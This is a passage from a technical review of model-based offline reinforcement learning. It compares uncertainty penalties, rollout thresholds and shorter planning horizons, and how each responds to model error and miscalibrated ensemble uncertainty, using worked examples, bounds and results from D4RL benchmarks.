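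RAVL may also score well without a penalty because its value pessimism protects the agent from some model errors. If the model wrongly predicts that Hopper will land in some unfamiliar position, the value networks' estimates for that position may diverge, and RAVL will then assign it a low value.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, a later paper, supports part of the claim. It trained agents with learned models and no penalty, and varied how soon the rollouts ended. With the strictest cutoff, scores fell to 5 or below on 16 datasets, and the value estimates were far higher than the returns the agents earned. With much longer rollouts, which reduce the weight of the final value estimate, the agents averaged 80.1 on the 12 D4RL robot datasets. At this length, adding a moderate penalty raised the average only slightly, to 80.4.

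Hopper's medium data is a large exception to this average. There, a well-chosen penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8 even with the longer rollouts. The final value estimate matters less in longer rollouts, so the penalty was probably correcting something other than that estimate, and model error is the obvious candidate.

Sims and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion depends on the benchmark. Models of its simulators are unusually accurate, especially over one to five steps, so edge-of-reach states are the main problem. Elsewhere, they expect model error and edge-of-reach states to occur together, and they don't settle how to balance the remedies. When they applied RAVL to tasks where the agent sees only camera images, they kept an uncertainty penalty with a weight of 10 because it worked better than no penalty.

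Model error also matters more in longer rollouts. Kidambi and colleagues' Hopper experiment and Li and colleagues' work on real robots both used rollouts of 100 steps or more. In both, agents exploited the model's mistakes when the safeguards against this were too weak.

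## What each response does to distant consequences

An invented 20-step task shows how a shorter planning horizon and an uncertainty penalty treat a distant loss. The agent's first action commits it to one of two plans. Plan A earns 1 per step but loses 100 at step 20, for a total of −80. Plan B earns 0.5 per step and loses nothing, for a total of 10. Performance is the undiscounted sum of the rewards, so B is better by 90.

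### A loss at step 20

Suppose the model predicts both plans correctly. The agent's choice then depends on how it adds up the rewards:

| How the agent plans | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 steps, no discounting | −80 | 10 | B |
| 5 steps, nothing afterwards | 5 | 2.5 | A |
| Discount factor of 0.9 | −4.7 | 4.4 | B |
| Discount factor of 0.8 | 3.5 | 2.5 | A |
| 5 steps and an accurate terminal value | −80 | 10 | B |

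At a discount factor of 0.9, the loss keeps about 14% of its weight, which is enough for the agent to reject A. At 0.8 it keeps 1.4%, and the agent chooses A. The agent switches to A when the factor falls below about 0.83. It loses nothing by discounting with a factor above that value, but loses the full 90 with a factor just below it.

The agent with a discount factor of 0.9 gets this right only because the loss is so large. Without discounting, any loss above 10 makes B the better plan. At 0.9 the loss has to exceed about 32 for the agent to choose B, and at 0.8 about 171. If the agent looks five steps ahead and counts nothing afterwards, no loss at step 20 is large enough to change its choice.

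The terminal value can be quite inaccurate and still lead the agent to B. After five steps, A is ahead by only 2.5, but it has reached a state worth −85, while B has reached one worth 7.5. The agent will choose B as long as the value function rates B's state more than 2.5 above A's, and the true gap is 92.5. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* argues more generally that acting greedily on an approximate value function can work badly, but that planning ahead with the same function can give near-optimal actions.

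None of these changes to the horizon helps if the model fails to predict the loss. The model predicts that A earns 1 at every step and B earns 0.5, so A scores higher at every discount factor and step limit. A terminal value could still account for the loss, but only if the agent learned that value from recordings that include it. A value function trained on the model's own rollouts would leave the loss out too.

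### The same task with an uncertainty penalty

An agent with an uncertainty penalty adds up all 20 rewards and subtracts λu at each step. The table shows the results for three versions of the task. In the third, B is unavailable, and the only way to avoid the loss is an unfamiliar plan C, which also earns 0.5 per step.

| What the model predicts | λ | Plan | Predicted return | Total penalty | Penalized return |
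|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loss, confidently | 2 | A | −80 | 0 | −80 |
| | | B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| No loss, but u = 0.5 over A's last 15 steps | 2 | A | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| | | B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| The loss, with C as the only alternative and u = 1 on all its steps | 2 | A | −80 | 0 | −80 |
| | | C | 10 | 40 | −30 |
| The same | 5 | A | −80 | 0 | −80 |
| | | C | 10 | 100 | −90 |

When the model predicts the loss confidently, the penalty does not reduce it, and the agent chooses B. A loss at step 20 counts as much as one at step 1, unless u is higher at step 20.

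When the model misses the loss but the networks disagree about A's later steps, the agent still chooses B. It has not discovered the loss, however. A's penalized return is 5 and its real return is −80, so the agent still overestimates A by 85. It makes the right choice because B's return of 10 happens to be higher than 5. If B had earned 0.2 per step, for a total of 4, the agent would have chosen A. Ruling out A in that case would take a λ above about 2.1. (If all the networks missed the loss and agreed with each other, u would be zero and no λ would help.)

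The penalty also has an effect only if the agent plans far enough ahead to reach the uncertain steps. The networks agree about A's first five steps, so an agent that plans only that far and uses no terminal value subtracts no penalty and chooses A, whatever λ is.

### Precautions that lead through unfamiliar states

When plan C is available, the uncertainty penalty can cause the harm it is supposed to prevent. The agent can predict that plan A will lose 100, and C would avoid this loss. At λ = 2 the agent chooses C. At any λ above 4.5 it chooses A, because it knows little about C and the penalty for that is too large, and it ends up 90 worse off than it would have with C.

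The agent's choice is reasonable by its own standard, because avoiding C would be safer if C could really turn out worse than −80. But u measures how uncertain the model is about the outcome, which may have little to do with how bad the outcome could be. The networks' predictions could differ on exactly where each of Hopper's joints will be and still all have it staying upright. A penalty on disagreement about the next state would still count against C. Penalizing disagreement about value, as MOBILE does, should be less prone to this mistake.

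Precautions are especially likely to be unfamiliar. A dataset recorded while everything went well, like the one from the real ANYmal D robot, contains few emergencies and few recoveries from them. An offline agent also cannot try the first steps of C to become less uncertain about it.

Combining the two responses can make this problem worse. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no penalty, the agent takes C, which scores 4.4 against −4.7 for A. With λ = 2 and no discounting, it also takes C. With both, C scores −13.2 and A still scores −4.7, so the agent takes A and accepts the loss. Discounting shrinks the loss at step 20 to 14% of its size but C's total penalty only to 44%, because C is uncertain from the first step. The largest λ at which the agent still takes C falls from 4.5 to about 1.04. A designer who lowers the discount factor should check λ again, even if the old value worked well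 before.

### Penalties that are the same for every plan

A penalty affects the choice only if it differs between plans. Suppose u is 0.5 at every step of both A and B, and λ is 2, so the agent subtracts 20 from each plan's score. If the model misses the loss, A's score falls from 20 to 0 and B's from 10 to −10. A still scores 10 more than B, and raising λ lowers both scores equally. Lehnert, Laroche and van Seijen (2018) note the underlying fact in *On Value Function Representation of Long Horizon Problems* that adding a constant to every reward shifts every value function by a constant.

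This holds only if all the plans last equally long. Suppose the agent could also end the task after five steps of B, for a return of 2.5. With a penalty of 1 per step, the short plan scores −2.5 and the full 20 steps of B score −10, so the agent stops early. To keep the penalty from changing the agent's choice in this way, Lehnert and colleagues also shift the value of the states in which a task ends. In Hopper, an episode ends when the robot falls, so a large penalty at every step could make an early fall look like the best plan.

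### When short planning costs little

Looking only five steps ahead caused a large loss in the example because the first action determined every later state, and those states had very different values. In many tasks the loss is smaller. Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), in *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, asked which properties of a task limit the loss from planning with a lower discount factor. They assumed an accurate model, so all the loss in their analysis comes from the lower discount factor.

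Two of their measures correspond to the two features of the example:

- **Value-function variation (κ)** is the largest difference in value between any two states, when the agent follows the best policy for the lower discount factor and uses that discount factor to compute the values. If κ is small, it matters little where the agent ends up.
- **Action variation (δ)** is the most that a choice of action can change the probabilities of the next state. For two actions in the same state, add up the absolute differences in the probability of every next state. δ is the largest such total, and it lies between 0 and 2. If it is 0, actions have no effect on where the agent goes.

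Half of δ, written d below, is the largest total variation distance between the results of two actions in the same state. With γₑ and γ as the evaluation and guidance discount factors, the bound is

loss ≤ (γₑ − γ) × d × κ / ( (1 − γₑ)(1 − γₑ(1 − d)) )

The proof splits a policy's value at γₑ into two parts, its value at γ and a weighted sum, over all later steps, of the value at γ of the agent's state at that step. The short-sighted policy by definition maximizes the first part, so any loss must come from the second. After k steps, the distributions of the agent's state under the short-sighted and far-sighted policies differ by a total variation distance of at most 1 − (1 − d)ᵏ, and being in a different state lowers the value by at most κ. Adding up these losses gives the bound.

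With γₑ = 0.99, γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, κ can be at most 10. The bound then takes these values:

| d | κ = 10 | κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 83 | 8.3 |
| 0.01 | 45 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The worst case, 90, equals the short-sightedness term in the 2015 bound of Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, which does not depend on a task's structure. Reducing κ lowers the bound in proportion. Reducing d has little effect until d is very small, because small influences add up. If each action shifts the next state's probabilities by 10%, an agent that keeps choosing differently can shift them by 65% after ten steps.

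κ is small if the agent can undo its mistakes quickly. Suppose it can get from any state to any other in three steps on average, and no reward is negative. A bad state is then worth at least 0.9³, or 73%, of the best one, because the agent can simply go there. κ is at most 2.7, and the bound falls from 90 to about 24. In the 20-step task the agent cannot leave plan A, and Hopper cannot get up after a fall. Short planning is riskier in tasks like these.

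Lehnert and colleagues use similar reasoning to identify a drawback of long planning horizons that is unrelated to model error. If mistakes are easy to undo, the best and worst actions in a state lead to almost the same return over a long horizon. With an average of three steps between states, the returns differ by at most 4% of the largest value at a discount factor of 0.99, compared with 34% at 0.9. A neural network that estimates values with an error of a few percent may therefore be unable to tell which action is best at the higher discount factor. In their fruit-collecting task, the values for long planning horizons were harder for networks to learn, even when the networks were trained on the true values.

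They also define the opposite case, a "Long Horizon Problem", in which the discount factor is close to 1 and planning with a lower one causes a significant loss. Their example offers a choice between a small reward almost at once and a larger one after many attempts that usually earn nothing. The loss appears suddenly when the planning discount factor becomes too low for waiting to look worthwhile, much as it does at 0.83 in the 20-step task.

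### Discount factors above which nothing changes

Every task with finitely many states and actions has a discount factor above which the best policy no longer changes. *On shallow planning under partial observability*, by Randy Lefebvre and Audrey Durand, calls this the Blackwell discount factor. For the choice between A and B, it is about 0.83. An agent that plans with a higher discount factor gains nothing from the longer horizon but is more exposed to model error.

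Lefebvre and Durand tighten the bound by measuring action variation only in states where the short-sighted and far-sighted policies choose different actions. Their measure is zero when the two policies agree everywhere, even in a task where actions matter enormously and the old measure would be large.

They then add the effect of model error, which the 2016 analysis left out. Their full bound has three parts. The first is the loss from short-sightedness described above. The second has the same form but measures action variation where the learned model's policy differs from the one an exact model would give. The third is the loss that model error causes at the lower discount factor γ, multiplied by (1 − γ)/(1 − γₑ), where γₑ is now the Blackwell discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and γₑ = 0.99, this multiplier is 10. A small κ reduces the first two parts, so in tasks where all states have similar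 values, an agent loses less from both short-sightedness and a faulty model.

For example, a recommender system that considers only the immediate reward loses nothing if the outcome of the next recommendation does not depend on the current one.

### When the agent cannot see the whole state

Lefebvre and Durand mainly study partial observability, where the agent's observation may not reveal the full state. A robot with one camera, for example, cannot see what is behind it. They prove that action variation measured over observations is never larger than over the underlying states. Value-function variation also tends to be smaller, because averages vary less than the numbers being averaged. If an agent cannot distinguish a state worth 2 from one worth 8, and both are equally likely, it has to treat each as worth 5.

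To test this, they generated 10,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions, and merged the states into 8, 6, 4, 2 or 1 observations. With fewer observations, the Blackwell discount factor tended to fall, and the loss from a low discount factor shrank. With a single observation, an agent that ignored the future entirely did as well as any other. But at high discount factors, the value-function variation was sometimes larger with fewer observations, which the theory allows when the agent's policy is a poor fit to the true states.

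These results compare agents that have short and long planning horizons but equally poor information. They do not show that distant consequences are less serious. If the agent in the 20-step task could not tell which of its actions started plan A, planning further ahead would not help it, but it could still lose 100.

A second experiment used CartPole, a simulation in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each step until the pole falls, up to 500. Lefebvre and Durand trained agents with PPO at five discount factors from 0 to 0.98 and added random noise to the sensor readings. Without noise, agents trained at 0.98 got the most reward. With moderate noise, agents trained at some lower discount factors did better, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task. PPO does not plan with a learned model, so this result supports the argument about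 partial observability but provides little evidence about model error.

### Events outside the agent's control

A hospital that allocates beds during a pandemic can control where patients go, but it cannot control how many arrive. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *Optimal discounting for offline Input-Driven MDP*, study tasks of this kind, in which outside events, called inputs, affect the rewards and transitions but do not depend on what the agent does. They assume the agent knows everything except how the inputs change, and prove that

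planning loss ≤ (γₑ − γ)R / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + γ/(1 − γ) × E × D

where R is the largest reward, E is the largest error in the predicted probabilities of the next input, and D measures how differently two inputs can affect future rewards. The first term is the familiar price of short-sightedness. The second is zero if the agent ignores the future, if it predicts the inputs perfectly, or if the inputs make no difference.

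A test of this pattern used small problems whose states form a ring. In these problems, one input partly or wholly reverses the effect of the agent's two actions. The best discount factor fell as the reversal became stronger and as the agent's predictions of the input became worse.

A later experiment tested MOPO on a version of CartPole in which the reward depends on the cart's position. The cart starts in a safe zone, where the reward is 0.5 per step. The reward is 1.25 in a "pay zone" to the left or right, and -0.25 anywhere else. The pay zone stays on one side in half of the settings and has a 90% chance of switching sides at every step in the other half. The agents always assumed that it would stay where it was.

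Where that assumption was correct, agents with higher discount factors did better because they accepted some lost reward to cross to the pay zone. Where it was wrong, agents that planned far ahead often did badly and sometimes failed catastrophically. A cart that waits on one side while the zone keeps switching averages about 0.5 per step, no more than it would have earned by staying in the safe zone, after losing reward to get there. The best discount factor therefore differed between settings within a single task. Lefebvre and Durand also prove that inputs with similar long-term effects should have similar best discount factors if the planning loss curves upward steeply enough around its minimum.

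All of these agents had an uncertainty penalty (λ = 0.5), but they still needed a shorter planning horizon. This is probably because the penalty came from an ensemble that had learned how the cart and pole move. The assumption about the pay zone was built into every rollout, so the networks' predictions could not differ on it, and the penalty could not reflect the error that mattered most. A lower discount factor reduced the damage without having to detect the error.

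## What happens when the uncertainty estimates are wrong

The CartPole agents had an uncertainty penalty, but it gave no warning about the pay zone because every rollout contained the same false assumption. Shared error is a similar failure in which all the networks in an ensemble make the same mistake, so they agree and u stays near zero. An uncertainty estimate can also be on the wrong scale, meaning too large or too small everywhere by roughly the same factor, or it can rank predictions wrongly, giving an accurate prediction a higher u than a bad one.

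These faults affect a penalty, a step limit and an uncertainty threshold differently. An agent with a threshold, like MOReL, ends a rollout once u exceeds a chosen level, which designers often set from the recorded data. MOReL uses a multiple of the largest disagreement in that data, and *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* uses a quantile, the level that u stays below on a chosen share of recorded steps.

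### The 20-step task with faulty estimates

In the 20-step task, plan A earns 1 per step and loses 100 at the end, while plan B earns 0.5 per step and loses nothing. Suppose the model fails to predict the loss, so its predicted totals are 20 for A and 10 for B. If the networks disagree only about A's last 15 steps and λ is 2, the penalty on A is 30 times the average u over those steps. The agent rejects A only if that average is above one third.

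The table compares this penalty with a threshold and a five-step limit. The threshold is the largest u in the recorded data, which is 0.2 when the estimates are on the right scale. With either the threshold or the step limit, nothing after the cutoff counts.

| Fault | u on last 15 steps of A | u on last 15 steps of B | Penalty: score of A and B | Threshold: score of A and B | Five-step limit: score of A and B |
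|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0 | 5 and 10 | 5 and 10 | 5 and 2.5 |
| All estimates 40% too low | 0.3 | 0 | 11 and 10 | 5 and 10 | 5 and 2.5 |
| Wrong ranking | 0 | 0.5 | 20 and −5 | 20 and 2.5 | 5 and 2.5 |
| Shared error | 0 | 0 | 20 and 10 | 20 and 10 | 5 and 2.5 |

When all the estimates are 40% too low, the agent with the penalty switches to A and ends up with −80. The agent with the threshold still chooses B, because the largest u in the data has also shrunk, from 0.2 to 0.12, and A's estimate of 0.3 is still above it. A threshold taken from the data rules out the same steps as long as the order of the estimates stays the same, so squaring them all would not change the choice either. This protection disappears if the designer sets the threshold to a fixed number such as 0.4, or if u is accurate on recorded steps and too low only in rollouts.

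Neither the penalty nor the threshold works when the ranking is wrong or the networks share the error. With the five-step limit, the agent chooses A in every row, because the limit doesn't use u and cuts off the plan before the loss. The limit does better when the model wrongly predicts a distant reward. Suppose the choice is between B and a plan D that earns nothing, but all the networks predict a reward of 100 for D at step 20. An agent that adds up all 20 steps chooses D, whatever its λ or threshold. With a five-step limit, D scores 0 and B scores 2.5, so the agent chooses B.

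### How much of MOPO's guarantee is left

MOPO's guarantee assumes that u is never smaller than D, the true distance between the model's prediction and the environment's behaviour. Suppose u can fall short by an amount δ, so that D is at most u + δ. The model can then overestimate the return by up to λ(u + δ) at each step, and the penalty removes only λu. Adding up what is left over gives

real return of π ≥ penalized return of π − λΔ(π)

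where Δ(π) is the discounted sum of δ over the policy's rollouts in the model. With a discount factor of 0.99, λ is 99. An average shortfall of 0.001 adds up to 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, which weakens the bound by 99 × 0.1 = 9.9 on a task where no policy can earn more than 100. With an average shortfall of just over 0.01, the correction exceeds 100 and the guarantee is worthless.

The comparison between the learned policy π̂ and any other policy π weakens in two places:

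real return of π̂ ≥ real return of π − 2λε(π) − λΔ(π) − λΔ(π̂)

Here ε(π) is the discounted sum of u, as before. Δ(π) may be small if π stays close to the data. Δ(π̂) is more worrying, because the agent searches for the highest penalized return and so tends to find places where the penalty is too small. This is model exploitation again, but the agent now exploits errors in the uncertainty estimate as well as in the model.

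Doubling λ restores the guarantee if u is always half of D, but no λ can restore it if u is zero where D is not. A lower discount factor reduces the damage in both cases, because the correction for a constant shortfall δ is γδ/(1 − γ)². For a shortfall of 0.001, the correction at a discount factor of 0.9 is 0.09, or 0.9% of the largest possible return of 10, compared with 9.9% at a discount factor of 0.99. An agent with a shorter planning horizon therefore depends less on accurate uncertainty estimates, although it still has the usual disadvantage of ignoring later rewards.

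### Estimates on the wrong scale

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tests the uncertainty estimates of Li and colleagues' robot model and finds that they rank errors correctly but are on the wrong scale. A threshold taken from the data could still work with such estimates, but a penalty would need a different λ. No single λ would be right if the scale were off by different amounts at step 10 and step 100.

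Uncertainty estimates can be too large as well as too small. Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024), in *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning*, found that an ensemble trained on Hopper data overestimated the error in its one-step predictions. They suggest that each network already predicts a spread of about the right size, and that treating the ensemble as a mixture adds the differences between networks to that spread.

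Their alternative is a single autoregressive model, which predicts the parts of the next state one at a time and uses each prediction as an input for the next. It can learn, for example, how the angle of Hopper's thigh depends on the other joints. On the medium data, the largest gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 0.056 for this model and 0.233 for the ensemble. Benechehab and colleagues then used each model's uncertainty as a MOPO penalty and got these scores on Hopper:

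| Dataset | Ensemble | Autoregressive model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 32.0 | 31.3 |
| Medium | 14.1 | 67.0 |
| Medium-replay | 29.0 | 70.6 |
| Medium-expert | 32.1 | 64.2 |

The better-calibrated model scored much higher on three of the four datasets. On the random and medium-expert datasets, its predictions ten steps ahead were less accurate than the ensemble's, but this may have mattered little because soft actor-critic learns from one step at a time. The evidence is thin, with only three runs per dataset, all on one robot. The scores also come from the best policy at any point in training, which a designer working offline could not identify. Other methods had already scored about 95 on the medium data.

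The scale of u also depends on details unrelated to model error, such as the number of networks in the ensemble. MOPO and MOReL both take the largest value across the ensemble, and Lu and colleagues found that these measures tend to grow as networks are added. A λ tuned for five networks may therefore be too large for fifteen. They found that the standard deviation of the ensemble's combined prediction was much more stable as the ensemble grew.

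In the same study, squaring that standard deviation to get the variance hardly changed how well it ranked errors but greatly changed performance. Variance never did well on Hopper but clearly beat the standard deviation on HalfCheetah. Using the variance penalizes the most uncertain steps relatively more, so the shape of u matters as well as its overall size.

Some recent work corrects the scale of the uncertainty estimates with conformal prediction, which compares them with actual errors on data held out from training. For example, if the error is at most three times the estimate on 95% of the held-out steps, the designer multiplies every estimate by three. *UNIQ* (2026) uses this kind of correction because the scale of ensemble disagreement varies between tasks, but it applies the correction to value estimates and has no learned model of the environment.

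*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) applies conformal prediction to the errors of a world model. A network learns how the size of the error varies between situations, and held-out data are used to set its overall scale. The guarantee holds only if errors during use resemble those in the held-out data. The method therefore collects these data from varied, randomized rollouts and keeps the planner within the region they cover. An offline agent looking for a better policy than the recorded one would tend to leave such a region, and it cannot collect new data to widen it.

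Another approach is to put off choosing λ. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses MOPO's uncertainty measure, but trains a set of policies that range from optimistic to pessimistic. Once the agent can act in the real environment, it chooses among them in each state. This avoids relying on a single λ, but only for agents that eventually go online.

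### Estimates in the wrong order

No correction to the scale can help if u is higher for accurate predictions than for bad ones. Lu and colleagues measured this with rank correlation, which is 1 if the uncertainty estimates and the actual errors are in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They first tested models on datasets recorded by policies other than the one behind their training data. They then tested them on rollouts from policies that had learned to exploit the model. The average correlations were:

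| Uncertainty measure | HalfCheetah, other datasets | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other datasets | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest difference between two networks (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

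The ensemble standard deviation scored best or tied for best throughout. On HalfCheetah, its score fell from 0.82 to 0.61 under policies that exploit the model, which the penalty is meant to prevent. There was no such drop on Hopper, so exploitation does not always make the ranking worse.

They also tested how well u picks out the worst 1% of errors. The ensemble standard deviation is higher for a step in the worst 1% than for a step outside it about 93% of the time (an AUC of 0.93). But steps outside the worst 1% outnumber those in it by 99 to 1, so even a small rate of false alarms produces more false alarms than correct ones. The average precision was about 0.25, meaning that, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds, only about a quarter of the steps above the threshold were among the worst. Flagging steps at random would give 0.01, so the measure is useful. Still, an agent that ended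 its rollouts at flagged steps would usually stop unnecessarily, and a penalty would mostly fall on steps that were not among the worst. For the worst 10% of errors, the average precision was 0.55.

Ensemble disagreement can become a poor guide to which of a world model's predictions have the largest errors when the model is used away from its training data. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 when the actions came from a policy for the task, and 0.03 when they were random. The correlation weakened as either the starting situation or the actions moved further from the training data. Combining disagreement with a measure of how close a prediction was to the training data improved the overall ranking.

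Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *SUMO*, use closeness to the data alone. They join the state, the action and the predicted next state into one list of numbers, find the most similar recorded transition, and set

u = log(distance to that transition + 1)

If the model predicts that a lunge ends in a clean landing and the data contain nothing like it, u is high even if every network agrees. In 100-step rollouts from unpenalized policies, u's rank correlation with error averaged 0.83 across 15 datasets, compared with 0.70 for MOPO's measure and 0.71 for MOReL's. The tests did not include the ensemble standard deviation, which had done best in Lu and colleagues' comparison. When u left out the predicted next state, its average over six of the datasets fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

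The new measure raised MOPO's average score from 59.7 to 69.3. It also raised the score of a modified MOReL, which simply ends uncertain rollouts, from 72.2 to 80.3. Better estimates helped by a similar amount whether the agent used them for a penalty or a threshold. The main drawback is the search for the nearest transition, which slows as the dataset grows.

Lu and colleagues found that models can be accurate far from any recorded transition, and suggested that this may be why learned models help offline agents. A penalty based on distance from the data would discourage the agent from using those accurate predictions.

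### Errors that all the networks share

Adding more networks does not help if they are all wrong in the same way. Networks of the same design may share an error because none of them can represent what the environment does. They may also share an error because the data is missing something. If every recording of Hopper comes from a dry floor, the networks can all make the same wrong prediction about how its foot will grip a wet one.

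SUMO can flag errors that all the models in an ensemble share if those errors are far from the data, because it does not depend on disagreement between the models. If Hopper's recorded state does not include how slippery the floor is, SUMO cannot flag the error caused by the wet floor, because Hopper's joint positions and the model's wrong prediction would both resemble the data.

A step limit cannot detect shared errors either, but it makes a rollout less likely to run into them. Suppose each predicted step has a 1% chance of entering a region where all the networks are wrong. A five-step rollout then has a 4.9% chance of entering it (1 − 0.99⁵), compared with 87% for a 200-step rollout (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). If a rollout that enters the region never leaves it, about 3% of all steps in five-step rollouts fall inside it, compared with 57% in 200-step rollouts.

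Both rollout lengths would be riskier in practice because the agent does not move at random. If the shared error makes the region look rewarding, the agent will learn to go there. Bootstrapping can then pass the inflated values back to earlier states, even if few rollouts enter the region. A shorter rollout produces less bad training data, but it does not stop the inflated values from spreading. An agent that ignores all rewards after the cut is safer in this respect.

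### Doing without uncertainty estimates

MOPO's lead author later argued for dropping these estimates altogether. Yu, Kumar and colleagues, in *COMBO*, describe a method that trains a value function on both recorded and predicted transitions. It lowers the values of state-action pairs that are more common in the model's rollouts than in the data, and raises the values of pairs that are more common in the data. In a simple task where the agent can store a separate value for each pair, the update is

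new value = usual training target − β × (ρ − d)/m

where ρ is how often the pair occurs in rollouts, d is how often it occurs in the data, m is how often it occurs in the mixture used for training, and β is a weight. Suppose half of the mixture comes from the data and half from the same rollouts. A pair that never occurs in the data then has m = ρ/2, so its value falls by 2β. The value of a pair that is equally common in both does not change.

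This formula does not include u, so agreement between the networks does not remove the penalty. But the method cannot distinguish good predictions from bad ones outside the data. For example, two lunges that are absent from the Hopper data each receive a penalty of 2β, even if the model is right about one and wrong about the other.

COMBO outperformed MOPO and MOReL on tasks that require going beyond the data. It scored 5,309 on the HalfCheetah jumping task, compared with 4,017 for MOPO and 3,229 for MOReL. On a task where a robot arm trained on data from opening a door must close it, COMBO succeeded 98% of the time, MOPO 66% and MOReL 43%. To explain this, the COMBO paper plots MOPO's uncertainty measure against the model's true error on the jumping task and the angled Ant task, and shows that a straight line fits poorly. It concludes that inaccurate uncertainty estimates may be the main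 reason the earlier methods did worse.

The evidence for that explanation is weak. The test covers only MOPO's measure, and a measure can rank errors well even when its relationship to them is far from linear. In MOPO's experiments on the jumping task, a penalty equal to the true model error did no better than the usual one, so poor estimates probably do not account for most of COMBO's lead. COMBO's pessimistic value estimates may instead have limited the kind of runaway value estimates that Sims and colleagues found with short rollouts.

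Lu and colleagues also doubt the explanation. Their tuned version of MOPO averaged 65.2 on D4RL, compared with 64.1 for COMBO. But they had the advantage of tuning in the simulator, whereas COMBO's settings came from a rule that uses only offline data.

COMBO also requires the designer to judge how accurate the model is. Its guarantee requires the weight β to be "large enough", and how large depends on the amount of data and the model's error. The designer no longer has to estimate uncertainty at every step, but still has to choose β without knowing the model's error.

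### Pessimism that becomes optimism

Another way to avoid estimating model error is to lower value estimates according to the spread among several value networks. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) shows that a common version of this can make some estimates too high. The paper studies model-free agents, but the problem comes from bootstrapping, which model-based methods also use.

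In the common version, all the networks learn from one shared training target, such as the average of their estimates for the next state minus the standard deviation. This seems cautious, but a neural network that lowers its estimate for one state may raise it for another. Suppose the spread is 1 at state X and 4 at state Y, and lowering the target at Y by 1 raises the estimate at X by 0.6. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total penalty at X is

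1 − 0.99 × 0.6 × 4 = −1.4

Subtracting a negative penalty adds 1.4 to the value of X, so uncertainty about Y makes X look better than it would with no penalty.

Ghasemipour and colleagues prove that an uncertainty penalty can become a bonus when the networks are very wide. In 221 of the 1,000 small random problems they generated, at least one state-action pair received a bonus. They solve this by giving each network its own training target and subtracting the standard deviation of the networks' estimates only at the end. Because a standard deviation cannot be negative, this final adjustment can never become a bonus.

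The choice between independent and shared targets mattered most in AntMaze. With 64 independent networks, their method scored 72.6 and 71.4 on the two largest-maze datasets, compared with 39.6 and 47.5 for the best earlier method in their comparison. Agents with shared targets failed completely, whether they used the average minus the standard deviation or the lowest estimate. On the simulated robots, taking the lowest of four estimates worked as well as independent targets, but with 64 networks the scores fell on 7 of 12 datasets.

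RAVL also uses the lowest estimate as a shared target, and it did well with 10 or 30 networks on the simulated robots. The problem therefore does not always arise, though it might on harder tasks. MOPO's penalties also reach earlier states through bootstrapping, so a value network that generalizes badly could in principle distort them in the same way.

Networks that shared most of their layers were also unreliable in AntMaze. Even fully separate networks sometimes needed an extra penalty on actions absent from the data, particularly when the data contained only expert behaviour. Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest that an ensemble cannot predict how badly an action will turn out if its training data contains no bad actions.

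### Choosing a horizon also requires a judgement

A fixed horizon does not use u, but the designer still has to decide how far to trust the model. Suppose the designer accepts a 5% chance that a rollout will enter a region where the model is badly wrong. If the risk is 0.1% per step, rollouts can last 51 steps. At 1% they can last 5 steps, and at 5% only 1. A designer who underestimates the risk by a factor of ten will choose rollouts about ten times too long.

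The easiest way to judge a model offline is to measure its one-step error on held-out data. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, found that this error can be a poor guide to planning over longer distances. Singh reproduced LeWorldModel, a world model that learns from images, on a task where a point must move through two rooms joined by a door, then compared an early version of the reproduction, the original release, and a corrected version of the reproduction. The error in the table is relative to predicting that nothing moves, so lower is better. Each goal was a position 25 or 100 steps later in a recording.

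| Model | One-step error | Success, goal 25 steps later | Success, goal 100 steps later, 50 steps allowed | Success, goal 100 steps later, 150 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early reproduction | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Original authors' model | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Corrected reproduction | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

The more accurate models did better on nearby goals, but the least accurate model was by far the best on distant ones. With 50 steps, the other two finished further from distant goals on average than an agent that moved at random, because they tended to overshoot. Giving them 150 steps barely helped.

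These results come from one task, with three models and 50 episodes per test. The two models that overshot also received three past images as input, while the early reproduction received one, so Singh could not separate the effect of accuracy from that of the longer input.

In every test, the planner looked ahead five blocks of five steps. A single plan could therefore reach a goal 25 steps away, but usually not one 100 steps away. For the distant goals, the planner had to compare plans by how close their last predicted state was to the goal, using that distance as a rough terminal value. This comparison may have been at fault, in which case a lower one-step error would not have fixed it.

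## Ending predictions where the model is unsure

A fixed horizon limits every prediction to the same number of steps, but a model can stay accurate for hundreds of steps from one state and go wrong on the first step from another. Several methods therefore use an estimate of the model's error to set the planning horizon for each prediction. Some also use this estimate to lower the predicted reward.

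### A separate horizon for each state

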